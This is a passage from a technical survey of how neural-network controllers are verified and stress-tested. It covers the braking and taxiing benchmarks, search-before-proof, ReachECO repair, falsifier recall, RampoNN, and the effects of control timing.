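| One symbolic calculation from the start for each step | Out of memory after 40 steps | 390 seconds |
| Symbolic calculation every 10 steps | Inconclusive | 9.7 seconds |
| CARV, with jumps of up to 10 steps | Proved | 9.3 seconds |

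The first method had to compute 648 × 52 = 33,696 sets and used all 32 gigabytes of memory. CARV needed only one-step boxes until step 35, when one of them touched the second obstacle. The fixed schedule took almost the same time as CARV but failed because it did not refine the sets near the obstacle enough. The fixed schedule succeeded only with jumps of eight steps, whereas CARV succeeded with every tested jump length from eight to 24 steps.

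Rober and How then enlarged the obstacles to see how much precision each method had to spare. Splitting the starting set still gave a proof when the radii grew by 0.11. CARV still gave one at 0.20 with 10-step jumps and at 0.29 with 24-step jumps, close to the limit of 0.33 for any method that uses boxes.

CARV has no replay step, so if refinement fails, it cannot determine whether the controller is unsafe or the analysis is too loose. It also takes longest when it fails, because it tries every refinement first, and all that work would be wasted on an unsafe controller.

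### Searching each cell before trying to prove it

In *Stochastic World Models*, Akinwande and colleagues avoid this waste by searching for failures first. Their procedure works as follows:

1. Divide the starting set into cells and take them one at a time.
2. Sample starting states from the cell and latent values for the surrogate, and simulate the resulting runs. Recompute any failing run in higher precision. If it still fails, mark the cell falsified and go to the next one.
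3. If no run fails, start a list Q of unproved pieces that contains the whole cell.
4. Apply forward analysis to Q. Adjust the slopes of the bounds, then split the pieces up to a fixed limit. Remove every piece that passes.
5. Apply symbolic analysis over several steps to the pieces that remain, and again remove those that pass.
6. For each piece still in Q, carry the forward set to an intermediate step. Use backward analysis to check whether any state in it could reach the unsafe set in the remaining time.
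7. Mark the cell certified if Q is empty and inconclusive otherwise.

In the braking system, the search draws 5,000 samples per cell, then a targeted search follows. Forward analysis certifies a piece once the upper bound on the car's speed reaches zero while the lower bound on its distance is still positive. It fails if the distance bound reaches zero first. The procedure tries the whole cell, then divides it into 2 × 2, 4 × 4 and 6 × 6 pieces, and for three difficult cells 12 × 12. It divides only distance and speed, so each piece must still be safe for the full range of latent values. The splits are uniform, and neuron splitting was off for the grayscale version. The procedure therefore divides a cell more finely when a proof fails, but doesn't use spurious runs to choose where to split.

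Sampling first saves computation because no sound analysis can certify a cell that contains a failing run. Without the search, the verifier would try every level of splitting and every later analysis on such a cell and still return "inconclusive". If each of the 3,464 falsified cells had used the full 3,600 seconds allowed for symbolic analysis alone, they would have added 3,464 GPU-hours to a procedure that took 1,043 in total. Sampling takes far less computation, since 5,000 runs of at most 238 steps need about 1.2 million network evaluations, which a GPU can perform in large batches.

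The proof methods may not be in the best order. Backward analysis comes last, but it certified more cells than the other methods combined, so using it before symbolic analysis might have saved time.

One failing run is enough to mark the whole cell unsafe, because a certificate must cover every state in it. The safe area lost is small if the cells are small. For a car that always brakes fully, the boundary between safe and unsafe starts is the curve d = v²/(2 · 7.93). On the 100-by-100 grid, this curve passes through about 194 cells, or 2 per cent. Marking them all unsafe loses only the safe part of each. Halving the cells' width and height would roughly halve the lost area but quadruple the number of cells to check.

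Akinwande and colleagues check the proofs for numerical errors less thoroughly than they check the failing runs. They compute the bounds in single precision and do not claim that the proofs account for rounding errors in this computation.

### Repairing the controller

A real counterexample also shows where the controller needs to change. The usual approach is to train the network further on the failing cases, but this can change its commands everywhere and create new failures. Kresse and colleagues also point out that repeated retraining may never end. Each retrained version is a different controller, so it needs its own proof.

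Their alternative, ReachECO, changes individual commands in controllers that give one fixed command per grid cell. It uses the failed reachability analysis to find commands that would have prevented the violation:

1. Compute the reachable boxes forward until one of them may enter the unsafe set, or a region from which ReachECO has already found that failure is unavoidable.
2. Look for a different command that keeps every state in that box safe for the next step.
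3. If there is none, go back one step and look for commands that keep the earlier box safe for two steps. Continue backwards in this way if necessary.
4. Combine the new commands with those from earlier repairs. Two repairs may need different commands in the same grid cell, so a constraint solver looks for a choice that satisfies them all. If none exists, go back further.
5. Resume the reachability analysis from the earliest step that the changes affect.

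On the Car2D task, ReachECO searched one step ahead 1,358 times, two steps ahead 88 times and three steps ahead seven times. Most violations could therefore be prevented at the last moment, but a method limited to one step would have missed the rest.

ReachECO also checks for one kind of false alarm before it repairs the controller. To limit the number of boxes, the verifier merges those in the same grid cell, which adds states that none of the original boxes contained. If a merged box fails, ReachECO recomputes it from its separate parents. If the violation disappears, merging caused it, and the verifier no longer merges boxes in that cell at that step. Errors in the enclosures of the dynamics can still cause false alarms, and ReachECO will then repair a controller that was already safe.

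One of the three docking controllers may have been repaired unnecessarily. It had no failures in 1,000 simulated runs, yet ReachECO had to change five grid cells before it could certify the controller. The changes left the average reward the same to three decimal places, so an unnecessary repair would have done little harm. A second controller passed without any changes. Before its repair, the third was safe in only 75.9 per cent of simulated runs from the starting region, and repair and verification together took about 65 minutes.

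On the car-following task with the gap between the cars limited to 30, remembering the hopeless regions cut the average time for repair and verification from 163 seconds to 29 seconds. When Kresse and colleagues supplied the exact boundary of the hopeless region, the time fell to 3 seconds.

They also compared ReachECO with further training on the same type of controller, limiting the gap to 100 and giving both methods the exact boundary. Both produced controllers that passed verification. ReachECO took 2 seconds and changed 8.2 per cent of the controller's commands, while further training took 25 seconds and changed 96.9 per cent.

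Any controller that ReachECO returns has passed the reachability analysis. The procedure always ends if the solver finds a compatible set of commands whenever one exists, but it may end without a repair. It is certain to find a repair only if some combination of the commands it tries is safe and the verifier's over-approximation is tight enough to prove it.

For docking, Kresse and colleagues saved time by not always returning to the earliest affected step after a repair. This could leave some earlier results out of date, so ReachECO issued a certificate only after a complete pass over the starting set that required no changes.

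## How much search misses when the unsafe set is known

Researchers have now determined whether each cell of the emergency braking grid is safe or unsafe. An earlier search of the same system missed one unsafe cell out of 3,464, and the verifier used in the same study failed to certify 3,867 safe cells. Both counts depend on the grid, and the first is weaker evidence about search in general than it looks.

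### Recall and precision

Falsifier recall is the share of the truly unsafe cells in which a search found a failure:

recall by cells = unsafe cells with a known failing run / all unsafe cells.

Alarm precision is the corresponding measure for a verifier, which in effect raises an alarm for every cell it cannot certify:

alarm precision = uncertified cells that are truly unsafe / all uncertified cells.

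Recall can also be measured by volume instead of by cells. *Part-X* (Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues, 2021) defines the falsification volume as the volume of the failing inputs divided by the volume of all permitted inputs. Recall by volume is then the share of the failing volume that the search has identified. But a single run is a point and has no volume, so this measure requires choosing how much of the space around each failing run to count as found. With a grid, the whole cell counts. If one cell covered the entire state space, any search that found a single failure would have a recall of 100 per cent, so a recall figure means little without the cell size.

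If the truly unsafe cells are unknown, a study can only bound recall and alarm precision. If a search falsifies F of N cells and a verifier certifies C, the number of unsafe cells is between F and N − C, so recall is at least F/(N − C). Alarm precision has the same lower bound, because at least F of the N − C uncertified cells are unsafe.

### Where the truth comes from

For the braking system, the unsafe set is known because every cell has a verdict. In a system with finitely many states, a program can decide whether each state is safe. Pranger, Chockler and colleagues do this for reinforcement-learning policies in *Test Where Decisions Matter* (2024), without looking up the policy's action in every state. For each state, they compute the highest and lowest probability of staying safe that any policy could have. They then look up the tested policy's action in the states where the choice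 matters most, delete the other actions in those states from the model, and recompute the probabilities. A state is safe once its lowest probability meets the required level, and unsafe once its highest probability falls below that level. When the two probabilities converge, every state has a verdict. For very large models, they group similar states and test only some from each group, but this can miss unsafe behaviour. Bak and Tran's rounded collision avoidance system could in principle yield an exact count too, but they stopped at the first path to a collision.

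A third source is a backward reachable set computed numerically. Chakraborty and Bansal divided the taxiing aircraft's offset, heading and distance along the runway into 101 values each, which gave about a million grid points. They rendered one camera image at each point and recorded the network's command. Then they solved an equation backwards in time to find, for each point, how close the aircraft would ever come to leaving the runway. This took 6.5 hours. Simulating a run from every point would have taken an estimated 67.5 days, because a simulation has to render a new image at each step. For an indoor robot with five state variables, the figures were 6.5 days and about 11,000 days.

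The resulting unsafe set is approximate because the grid leaves out the images between its points. The 2024 follow-up explains that *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* replaces the grid with a learned approximation to handle larger systems. That approximation adds its own error. A search scored against such a set could be penalized for missing failures that do not exist.

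### The braking system, cell by cell

Cai and colleagues simulated 5,000 runs from each of the 10,000 cells, 50 million in all, and found failures in 3,463 cells. Their best analysis certified 2,669 cells and left 3,868 inconclusive. At that stage, the simulations' recall could have been from 47 to 100 per cent.

In September 2026, Akinwande and colleagues resolved the whole grid with their combination of search and proof. They falsified 3,464 cells and certified 6,536, including all 2,669 that the earlier study had certified. The two sets of verdicts fit together exactly:

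| Earlier verdict | Truly unsafe | Safe |
|---|---|---|
| Falsified by simulation | 3,463 | 0 |
| Certified | 0 | 2,669 |
| Inconclusive | 1 | 3,867 |
| Total | 3,464 | 6,536 |

The simulations had therefore found 99.97 per cent of the unsafe cells.

The verifier's alarms were much less informative. Without the simulations, it would have left 7,331 cells uncertified, and only 47 per cent of those were unsafe, compared with 35 per cent of all cells. An engineer who treated all 7,331 as unsafe would have given up 59 per cent of the safe cells. The one-step analysis certified nothing, so its precision was also 35 per cent, and two steps raised it only to 36 per cent.

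Most of these false alarms came from rounding sets to the grid, and precision was higher when the controller acted less often. Precision was at least 83 per cent for the 10 Hz controller and at least 91 per cent for the 5 Hz one, based on the lower bound F/(N − C). The recall of the simulations has the same lower bounds.

The extra unsafe cell came to light through more searching. What the proofs added was the knowledge that no further unsafe cells remained.

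### What the answer cost

The full analysis to determine the unsafe set took 1,043 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100 processors. About 1,030 of those hours went to the 3,868 cells that the earlier study had left open, an average of 16 minutes per cell. The 2,669 cells that were already certified took less than 14 seconds each.

Akinwande and colleagues contrast their total with 374 GPU-hours for the earlier study, but the two figures are hard to compare. Cai and colleagues added up times from several machines with different processors. They also list the 374 hours in their appendix as the time for the 10 Hz controller, while the verdicts in the table are for 20 Hz.

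The colour version of the benchmark is only partly finished. It uses a new image generator whose latent variable is the sun's height, from 0 to 90 degrees. The table shows which method settled the cells in each version.

| | Grayscale | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| Falsified by search | 3,464 | 3,498 |
| Certified by forward analysis | 2,208 | 305 |
| Certified after tightening bounds and splitting | 551 | 156 |
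| Certified by symbolic analysis | 3 | 0 |
| Certified by backward analysis | 3,774 | 4,216 |
| Unresolved | 0 | 1,825 |
| GPU-hours | 1,043 | 550 |

Of the 1,825 unresolved colour cells, 1,822 are still waiting for analysis and three have been analysed without a verdict, so the unresolved cells can't yet be counted as false alarms. Until the remaining cells are analysed, the search's recall can only be placed between 66 and 100 per cent. Akinwande and colleagues expect the complete analysis to take about 3,600 GPU-hours if computing time rises as it did for the grayscale version, where the first 80 per cent of cells took 160 hours and the rest took 880.

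They also had to change the controller, replacing the attention network that estimates distance in the released colour version with a convolutional one, which is easier to bound. In a separate test with a budget of 10 GPU-hours, the procedure certified 120 cells with the convolutional network, 55 with an attention network of similar size and 10 with an attention network of the released size. The network of the released size was the most accurate, with an average distance error of 17 centimetres compared with 38 for the other two.

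### Why the search did so well

Most of the unsafe cells would be unsafe with any controller. By a rough calculation with the benchmark's braking constants and time step, about 3,300 of the 3,464 contain a state from which even full braking cannot prevent a collision. Listing these cells from the stopping-distance formula, without running the network, would give a recall of about 95 per cent.

A stricter measure would exclude unavoidable failures. *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems* (2026) defines a fault as an action of the tested policy that may lead from a state where some policy could stay safe to one where none can. In the braking system, roughly 150 unsafe cells remain after removing those from which no controller could stay safe. Even if the missed cell was among them, the search found more than 99 per cent, so unavoidable failures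 only partly explain its high success rate.

How much search misses also depends on how densely it samples. With two state variables, 5,000 samples per cell are spaced on average about 8 millimetres apart in distance and 4 millimetres per second apart in speed, which leaves little room for a failure to go undetected. With six state variables, the same spacing within a cell would take 5,000³, or 125 billion, runs.

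The unsafe cells also form a large block, and most of them are unsafe throughout. If one run in 1,000 from a cell fails, 5,000 independent runs have less than a 1 per cent chance of missing every failure. If one in 10,000 fails, the chance is about 61 per cent. Sampling is therefore likely to miss a cell only where the edge of the block cuts off a tiny unsafe corner. If we treat that edge as a smooth curve with the slope of the stopping-distance formula, we would expect 5,000 samples per cell to miss one or two such corners across the whole grid. Sampling actually missed one cell, which fits this explanation, although Akinwande and colleagues do not say where that cell lies.

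Finally, the images barely vary. Cai and colleagues list the generator's four latent variables as draws from a standard normal distribution, but their verification problem restricts each to within 0.01 of zero. Less than 1 per cent of normal draws fall in that range, and all four values do so in only about four in a billion sets. The starting distance and speed therefore probably determine almost everything about a run, so the search was close to a search over two numbers, despite the many latent values in each run. The sun's height in the colour version may be a harder test.

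### Thin and rare failures

Recall would be lower than the 99.97 per cent on this grid for systems whose failures are rarer. Suppose a braking failure required one latent variable to be in the top tenth of its range for five steps in a row, starting at one particular moment. One random run in 100,000 would meet that condition. If 1,000 cells contained such a failure and no other, 5,000 runs per cell would find it in about 49 of them, a recall of 5 per cent. In the ACAS Xu encounters with changing vertical separation, one random run in 21 million failed. At that rate, all 50 million braking runs would have produced two or three collisions.

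Recall by cells also hides differences between failures in the same cell. *Simulation-Based Testing of RCM-Constrained Robotic Software via Task Manifolds* (2026) gives an example from robots whose tool has to pivot about a fixed point. One test strategy tried inputs in every cell of a 5,075-cell grid but missed four of the study's failure patterns, because different inputs in one cell can cause different failures. A strategy can therefore find a failure in every unsafe cell and still miss a whole kind of failure.

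Random simulation of the taxiing controller took an average of 145 runs to hit the side-marking failure. At that rate, a small test of 100 runs would miss the failure half the time, and a 95 per cent chance of seeing it would take about 430 runs. Chakraborty and Bansal did not report what share of the computed unsafe set their random runs covered, although they could have calculated it from the set.

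### Other searches scored against a known target

Few studies score a search against a known set of failures, and those that do rarely use the same measure. The measure closest to recall by volume comes from a study of an automated parking system with a learned object detector and a conventional path planner. In *Can Search-Based Testing with Pareto Optimization Effectively Cover Failure-Revealing Test Inputs?*, Sorokin, Safin and Nejati (2024) varied the car's speed, a pedestrian's speed and the moment the pedestrian starts to cross. They simulated 25 values of each, or 15,625 combinations, in about 43 hours and used the failing combinations as the reference set. They then gave each search 2,000 simulations and scored it by the average distance from each reference failure to the nearest failure the search had found.

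Neither an evolutionary search nor a swarm search covered the failures better than random testing. Adding a reward for variety narrowed the gap by about half on average across the parking system and a digit classifier, but did not close it. Sorokin and colleagues attribute this to the objective, which is to minimise the distance to the pedestrian while maximising the car's speed at that moment. The searches therefore converge on the curve of best trade-offs between the two instead of spreading across the area that the failures fill.

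The reference set may itself miss small failure regions, because neighbouring grid points differ by about 0.1 metres per second in the car's speed and 0.2 seconds in the pedestrian's start time. A search that also missed such a region would not score any lower. Sorokin and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out such regions, though the scores had stabilised at 25 values per variable.

*TESTNAV* (2026) reports the opposite result for a similar search. The search looks for combinations of input disturbances that do the most damage while changing the input least, and the paper measures how quickly each method finds the full set of best trade-offs between the two. On one benchmark, the area under the recall curve was 0.704 for this search, 0.557 for a greedy search and 0.510 for random search. The random result is as expected, since trying every combination once in random order should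 give about 0.5. The two studies are compatible because the *TESTNAV* search was meant to find the best trade-offs, while Sorokin and colleagues wanted to find every failure.

Another way to know exactly how many failures there are to find is to plant them. *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car* (2019) describes a test with seven faults planted in a simulated car's software. Random road maps exposed an average of 4.50 faults (64 per cent), and maps chosen to cover more situations exposed 5.05 (72 per cent), a difference too small to matter in practice. Two faults were especially hard to expose with random maps, probably because they appeared only when the car overtook. Planted faults may be easier or harder to find than the mistakes a network learns by itself.

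Reported coverage is higher for single decisions. Marzari and colleagues compare methods that map the inputs for which a policy chooses an unsafe action. For a vertical collision avoidance network, exact enumeration took 6,352 seconds, while three approximate methods covered 90 to 91 per cent of the unsafe inputs in 0.3 to 12.8 seconds. Coverage was 75 to 77 per cent for cart-pole and lunar lander policies and 79 to 90 per cent for an aircraft formation task. They list an exact result only for the collision avoidance network, so the other percentages are presumably based on an estimate of the total.

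The braking result measures whole runs of a learned controller from known unsafe starts, but none of these other figures does. The nearest comparison is Delecki and colleagues' test on hand-written controllers, where adaptive stress testing covered at most 3 per cent of the reference failures. That test searched long sequences of disturbances for one likely failure, whereas the braking search sampled every cell separately and needed only one failure in each.

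## Using proofs to narrow the search

In the braking study, searching each cell first avoided attempts at proofs that could not succeed. The verifier can also run first, so that the falsifier can skip any part of the search space it certifies and use all its runs on the rest.

A search can skip a region proved safe without risking a missed failure only if the proof covers everything the simulator can do there. The proof must apply to the same network and unsafe set, cover at least as many time steps as the simulated runs, and allow for every disturbance and motion the simulator can produce. Bak and Tran's proof for a fast ownship covers only the rounded version of ACAS Xu, so a search of the original networks could miss a collision if it used the proof to skip those speeds.

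### How much skipping gains

Suppose a random run fails with probability p and starts in the certified region with probability v. No run from that region fails, so all the failures come from the remaining share of runs, 1 − v. If the search draws only from those, its failure rate is

p / (1 − v),

and it finds failures 1/(1 − v) times as often. The share v equals the certified share of the volume only if the search draws its starting states uniformly.

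On the braking grid, Cai and colleagues certified 27 per cent of the cells, so a random search of the rest would find failures 1.36 times as often as a search of the whole grid. The later analysis certified 65 per cent, which raises the factor to 2.9. No proof can certify more of that grid, because every remaining cell contains a failure.

When failures are rare, the verifier has to certify a much larger share of the starts. If one run in 100,000 fails overall, v must reach 99.9 per cent before one in a hundred runs from the uncertified starts fails. Certifying the first 90 per cent makes the search ten times as productive, and going from 99 to 99.9 per cent multiplies its productivity by ten again. The last few cells therefore matter most, and they are often the hardest to prove.

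The proof also has to be worth its computing time. If a fraction p of runs fail, a random search needs 1/p runs on average to find its first failure. Skipping a certified region that accounts for a fraction v of the runs saves v/p of them. With 27 per cent certified and one failure in 100,000 runs, the saving is 27,000 runs, which a fast simulator can complete in seconds or minutes. The braking proofs took hundreds of GPU-hours. Skipping the certified region is therefore more worthwhile if each simulation is slow or the proof already exists. But slow simulators are often the most detailed ones, and a proof about a simpler model may not hold for them.

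Certified regions also make a search that finds no failures more informative. If n random runs from the uncertified region all end safely, the 3/n rule bounds the failure rate in that region, and the bound for the whole space is (1 − v) · 3/n, where v is the certified fraction. With 99.9 per cent of the space certified, a thousand safe runs give a bound of three failures per million runs, compared with three per thousand without certification.

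None of this helps if failures are spread thinly over all the starting states. If every cell has some unlikely sequence of disturbances that can cause a failure, the verifier can't certify any cell, and v is zero. To narrow the search, the verifier would have to rule out sequences of events instead of starting states.

### Ruling out sequences of decisions

*Rampo* (Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry, 2024) looks for failures in control programs made of if-else branches. A program with k branches that runs H times can follow up to kᴴ sequences of branches, or 59,049 for three branches and ten runs.

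Rampo first uses a constraint solver to find the range of commands each branch can issue. It then uses S-TaLiRo, an established falsification tool, to search for a failing run of the physical system with commands anywhere in those ranges. If S-TaLiRo finds one, Rampo narrows the ranges to the branches along that run and checks whether the real program can fail in the same way. If S-TaLiRo finds none, Rampo discards that group of sequences.

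Tsujio and colleagues tested Rampo on a simulated drone that moves vertically, must stay below a height limit, and has a control program with three branches. Rampo found 14 failing branch sequences in 191 seconds, using 50 calls to S-TaLiRo. Fifty runs of S-TaLiRo alone, with different random seeds, found nine in 147 seconds. At the same average pace, S-TaLiRo would have found about 12 in 191 seconds, so part of Rampo's lead comes from its longer running time. The reported speed-ups of 3 to 98 times are relative to a brute-force method that divides the starting states into boxes and runs S-TaLiRo on each.

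Rampo discards sequences because a search found nothing, which is not a proof. S-TaLiRo relies on random optimisation and can miss failures, so Rampo can throw away a group that contains one. Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry (2025), in *RampoNN*, replace this step with reachability analysis:

1. Find the range of commands each branch can issue, as before.
2. Use a neural network trained on simulation data to predict how the physical system moves. Bound the states that each sequence of branches can lead to, and widen the bounds to allow for the network's prediction error.
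3. Pass these states through a second network, built directly from the safety requirement, to bound the robustness score ρ.
4. If the lower bound on ρ is above zero, discard the sequence and all its continuations as safe. If the upper bound is below zero, mark them unsafe. Otherwise add one more decision and repeat, leaving out branches whose conditions cannot hold in the computed states.
5. Let S-TaLiRo search the sequences that remain.

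An early verdict saves the most work. In a program with four branches and ten decisions, proving safety after the third decision removes 4⁷, or 16,384, complete sequences. The abstract also mentions ranking the remaining sequences by their potential to cause a violation, but the published algorithm takes sequences from a simple queue and sorts them into classes without a scoring rule.

Both benchmarks use hand-written controllers, not learned ones. One is an industrial control program that must keep the water in a tank at or below a height of 8 for 30 seconds. The other is an engine controller that switches between four formulas. For 30 seconds, either the vehicle's speed must stay below 100 miles per hour or the engine's below 4,300 revolutions per minute. The neural networks represent only the physical system and the requirement. The results therefore show that reachability analysis can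 direct a search, but not how well this works when the controller is a network. ACAS Xu would produce a similar tree, with five possible advisories every second, but a verifier would have to find the states that lead to each advisory by analysing a network instead of reading a few comparisons in the code.

Tsujio and colleagues compared RampoNN with three other methods on sequences of two to ten decisions, with a three-hour limit. S-TaLiRo, used on its own, ran out of time and missed failures that needed long sequences. Rampo covered the whole tree but found fewer failures than RampoNN. A version of RampoNN with ordinary ReLU networks had such loose bounds that it discarded almost nothing, and it also ran out of time.

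The RampoNN paper reports that the tool accelerates the search by up to 98.27 per cent, but does not specify the baseline or the number of decisions for that figure. The search was about 58 times as fast if the figure means 98.27 per cent less time, but only about twice as fast if it means 98.27 per cent more speed.

The tighter bounds come from activation functions built from Bernstein polynomials, whose coefficients directly bound their values. Even so, the bounds for the two most accurate engine models enclosed 18 and 20 times the volume that random samples covered. (The paper's text gives the larger excess as 19 per cent, but its table lists 1,900 per cent.) ReLU networks with the same layers gave volumes thousands of times too large.

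RampoNN can safely discard sequences only if the allowance for prediction error in step 2 covers the network's largest error. Tsujio and colleagues assume that an upper bound on this error is available. Testing a network on sample data gives its average error, but the largest error could occur in a state that the samples missed. If the largest error exceeds the assumed bound, RampoNN could discard a sequence that fails in the real system.

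The proof and the search must also assume the same disturbances. In the 2024 study, Rampo found one failing sequence in the engine program with exact sensors, and another when both sensor readings could be wrong by up to 2 per cent. A proof that assumed exact sensors would not justify skipping the second sequence in a search that allows sensor errors.

A final experiment used RampoNN to help repair the engine program. It found a failure in the first version within 40 seconds and a different one in the second version after about a minute. It found none in the third version after 17 minutes. But the third version is the same program as the engine benchmark, in which the earlier experiment found failures. Tsujio and colleagues do not explain the difference, so the failure to find any in the third version is weak evidence that the repair worked.

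### Regions where the camera sees the same image

A digital camera can take the same picture from slightly different positions, because a small movement does not always change which pixels an object covers. Habeeb, Deka and colleagues use this in *Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems* to search for collisions involving a drone steered by a learned controller. The controller is a neural network that receives an image of 49 by 49 pixels about 30 times a second and tells the drone to turn left, go straight or turn right.

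They call a set of positions with identical pictures an image-invariant region. The controller gives the same command throughout such a region, so the verifier needs to run the network only once per region. Pixels map many positions to the same network input, as does the rounding step that Bak and Tran added to ACAS Xu. The scene consists of coloured triangles, and the rendered image depends on which pixel each corner falls into, so the region around a position is essentially the set of positions that keep every corner in the same pixel.

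The search for collisions works as follows:

1. Split the starting area into image-invariant regions and run the network once for each.
2. Give each region a priority, which is the cosine of the angle between the commanded direction and the direction towards nearby obstacles.
3. Take the region with the highest priority and move it as commanded. Record a collision if any part of it hits an obstacle on the way.
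4. Split the moved region into new image-invariant regions and continue until they reach the target.

After each collision, the search moves on to other regions, so it finds failures in different places instead of the same one repeatedly. Every position in a region moves in the same way, so the calculation adds no unreachable states, and the collisions it finds can actually occur.

Habeeb and colleagues compared this with simulations from random starting points, ordered by the same priority rule. The drone started in a cube one centimetre wide and had to fly 9.5 metres. Each method had 30 minutes per scene. The last column gives the time their basic verifier took to find a collision. That verifier also uses image-invariant regions but stops at the first collision.

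| Edges in the scene | Collisions found by simulation | Collisions found by region search | First collision, region search | First collision, verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39 | 0 | 1 | 291 s | 13 s |
| 42 | 0 | 4 | 27 s | 6 s |
| 51 | 0 | 6 | 141 s | 7 s |
| 57 | 0 | 12 | 88 s | 4 s |
| 78 | 0 | 7 | 55 s | 334 s |
| 171 | 0 | 3 | 273 s | 190 s |
| 786 | 0 | 3 | 709 s | 69 s |
| 45 | 15 | 3 | 97 s | – |
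| 186 | 23 | 8 | 357 s | – |

In the seven scenes where collisions were rare, only the methods based on regions found any. In the two scenes where collisions were common, simulation found its first one within a second and found more in total than the region-based methods, because a single run takes much less time than computing a region. The verifier found its first collision sooner than the region search in six of the seven scenes where times are available for both. The verifier follows the first region it finds, while the region search has to compute all the regions in an area before it can rank them.

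The method relies on a simple simulator in which the camera always points in the same direction, even when the drone turns, and the obstacles do not move. Pixel noise or changing light would produce different pictures within one region, so a single run of the network would no longer represent the whole region.

### Skipping decisions of a learned policy

The safety bounds that Pranger and colleagues compute for reinforcement-learning policies justify skipping states, provided the model of the environment is correct. Once a state's lower bound is high enough, the testing program doesn't need to look up the policy's action there.

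One test used a policy that must cross a small grid without slipping into lava. The agent's position and direction give 196 states. The program settled all of them, 145 as safe and 51 as unsafe, after looking up the policy's action 33 times. When it chose states at random and calculated bounds the same way, it had to look up the action in almost every state. Both versions can skip states that are already settled, so the sixfold reduction in lookups comes from choosing the decisions that matter most.

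For a skiing game with about 2.2 million states, the version that groups similar states tested a fifth of each group. It needed up to five times fewer tests than treating each state separately, but lost the guarantee.

### When the abstraction is only a guide

*Verification-Guided Falsification for Safe RL via Explainable Abstraction and Risk-Aware Exploration* (Le, Shefin and colleagues, 2025) applies a verifier and then a guided search to reinforcement-learning policies. A method called CAPS groups the states in recorded runs into clusters and draws a graph of the moves between them. The risk critic, a network trained to predict future safety costs, labels each cluster safe or unsafe. Storm, a model checker for systems with random behaviour, then calculates whether the policy has at least the required probability of reaching its goal without entering an unsafe cluster.

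The search starts from the recorded states with the highest estimated risk. Five other networks estimate how well the recorded data cover the current state. If their outputs are close to one another, the search treats the state as well covered and changes it to make it less so. It then continues the run with the policy's actions.

Le and colleagues tested two navigation tasks, Maze and Navigation2, and a simulated insulin-dosing task, with a limit of 100 runs. Storm found between 5 and 11 violations per task. The guided search found 94 in Maze and 86 in Navigation2, more than either of the other two guided searches. DRLFuzz, one of those two, found the most in the dosing task, with 100. They did not test plain random sampling, so the results do not show how much the guidance helped.

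These counts may also include false alarms. The published algorithm records a violation when the risk critic's estimate exceeds a threshold, even if the run has not entered the unsafe set. The same critic also labels the clusters and chooses the starting states, so its errors can affect every stage. Storm's counterexamples may also be spurious because they are paths through grouped states.

The graph is not sound enough to justify skipping states, because it contains only moves that appear in the recorded data and can leave out a path to failure. The action assigned to a cluster also often differed from the policy's own action. The two matched in 83 per cent of clusters in Navigation2, but only 51 per cent in Maze and 37 per cent in the dosing task. When Le and colleagues grouped the states with a standard clustering method instead, Storm found no violations in Maze or the dosing task, although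 the policies were the same.

In another experiment, a falsifier that skipped everything Storm had cleared would have missed every violation the search reported. Le and colleagues added a safety shield, which switches to a more cautious policy when the estimated risk is high. Storm then found no violations in either navigation task, but the search still reported 63 in Maze and 57 in Navigation2.

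Le and colleagues do not recommend skipping, and state that finding no violations in the graph does not establish safety. Their theorem limits the probability of missing a violation, but it assumes that every unsafe run either appears in the graph or starts in a cluster marked high-risk. The shield experiment gives reason to doubt that assumption.

An unsound abstraction can still be used to prioritise the search, as long as the search keeps sampling the regions marked as safe. Suppose the abstraction marks 99 per cent of the starting states as safe, and the search starts 10 per cent of its runs from those states and the rest from the remaining 1 per cent. If the abstraction is right, the search finds failures 90 times as often as uniform sampling, compared with 100 times if it skipped the states marked as safe. If the abstraction is wrong, the search can still find a failure among those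 states, but it needs about ten times as many runs as uniform sampling.

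## When the verified model differs from the simulator

A proof about TaxiNet or the braking system covers a few equations of motion and a perception surrogate. Stress tests often run in more detailed simulators, such as X-Plane for aircraft or CARLA for cars. The model and the simulator can differ in how the vehicle moves, when the controller acts, when the analysis checks for failure, and what the camera shows. Because of any of these differences, a controller proved safe in the model can still fail in the simulator, and a counterexample found in the model may be impossible in the simulator.

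### Dynamics

The closed-loop definition includes a term ε for physical disturbances, which could also account for errors in the equations of motion. Akinwande and colleagues set this term to zero in their definitions of the taxiing and braking systems, so the guarantees assume that the vehicle follows the equations exactly.

Suppose a wet road reduced the car's maximum deceleration by a tenth. From 25 metres per second, the stopping distance would grow from about 39 to 44 metres, an increase of about seven grid cells. Any certified cells between those two distances would contain starting states that end in a collision. If the brakes were stronger than the model assumes, some of the counterexamples near the boundary would not end in a collision.

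Small errors can also add up. Suppose a crosswind missing from the model pushes the taxiing aircraft sideways at 0.1 metres per second. Over one time step of 0.05 seconds, the model's position is wrong by only 5 millimetres, so comparing it with the simulator over one step would make the error look harmless. But the aircraft has to point about 1.1 degrees into the wind to cancel the drift, and the steering law holds that heading only at an offset of about 70 centimetres.

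### Timing between control steps

An analysis that checks for failure only at control steps can miss a failure between them, as with fast aircraft in the ACAS Xu model. The effect is much smaller for TaxiNet. With perfect estimates, an aircraft at the runway's edge could cross the edge and return within the one second that the controller holds its command, but it would overshoot by only about 10 centimetres, by a rough calculation.

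How often the controller acts also matters. The competition's pendulum problem showed that a counterexample at one rate may not occur at another.

ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, analysed TaxiNet with a steering command that changes continuously. They kept the generated images and the 128-by-128 grid from the earlier proof. For each cell, the method works as follows:

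1. Simulate random starts from the cell over one time step. Draw a box around the start and end states and enlarge it.
2. Fit a linear formula that predicts the steering command from the offset and heading inside the box. Record how far the network's command departs from it in each direction.
3. Use the reachability tool CORA to compute the states the aircraft can reach in continuous time, with the linear formula plus that error as its steering.
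4. If the computed set leaves the box at any time during the step, enlarge the box and start again.

They also analysed controllers that update at fixed rates:

| Command updates | Cells certified to stay on the runway |
|---|---|
| Once a second | 90% |
| Twice a second | 89% |
| 10 times a second | 76% |
| 100 times a second | 0% |
| Continuous | 84% |
| Continuous, with 10 per cent wider error bounds | 83% |

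An aircraft that receives 100 commands a second should move almost exactly like one with continuous steering. So if the continuous result is right, most of the cells that the verifier could not certify at 100 updates a second were false alarms. The verifier rounds the reachable set to whole cells at every update. The continuous analysis builds the linear steering formula into the equations of motion, so it rounds only at the end of each step.

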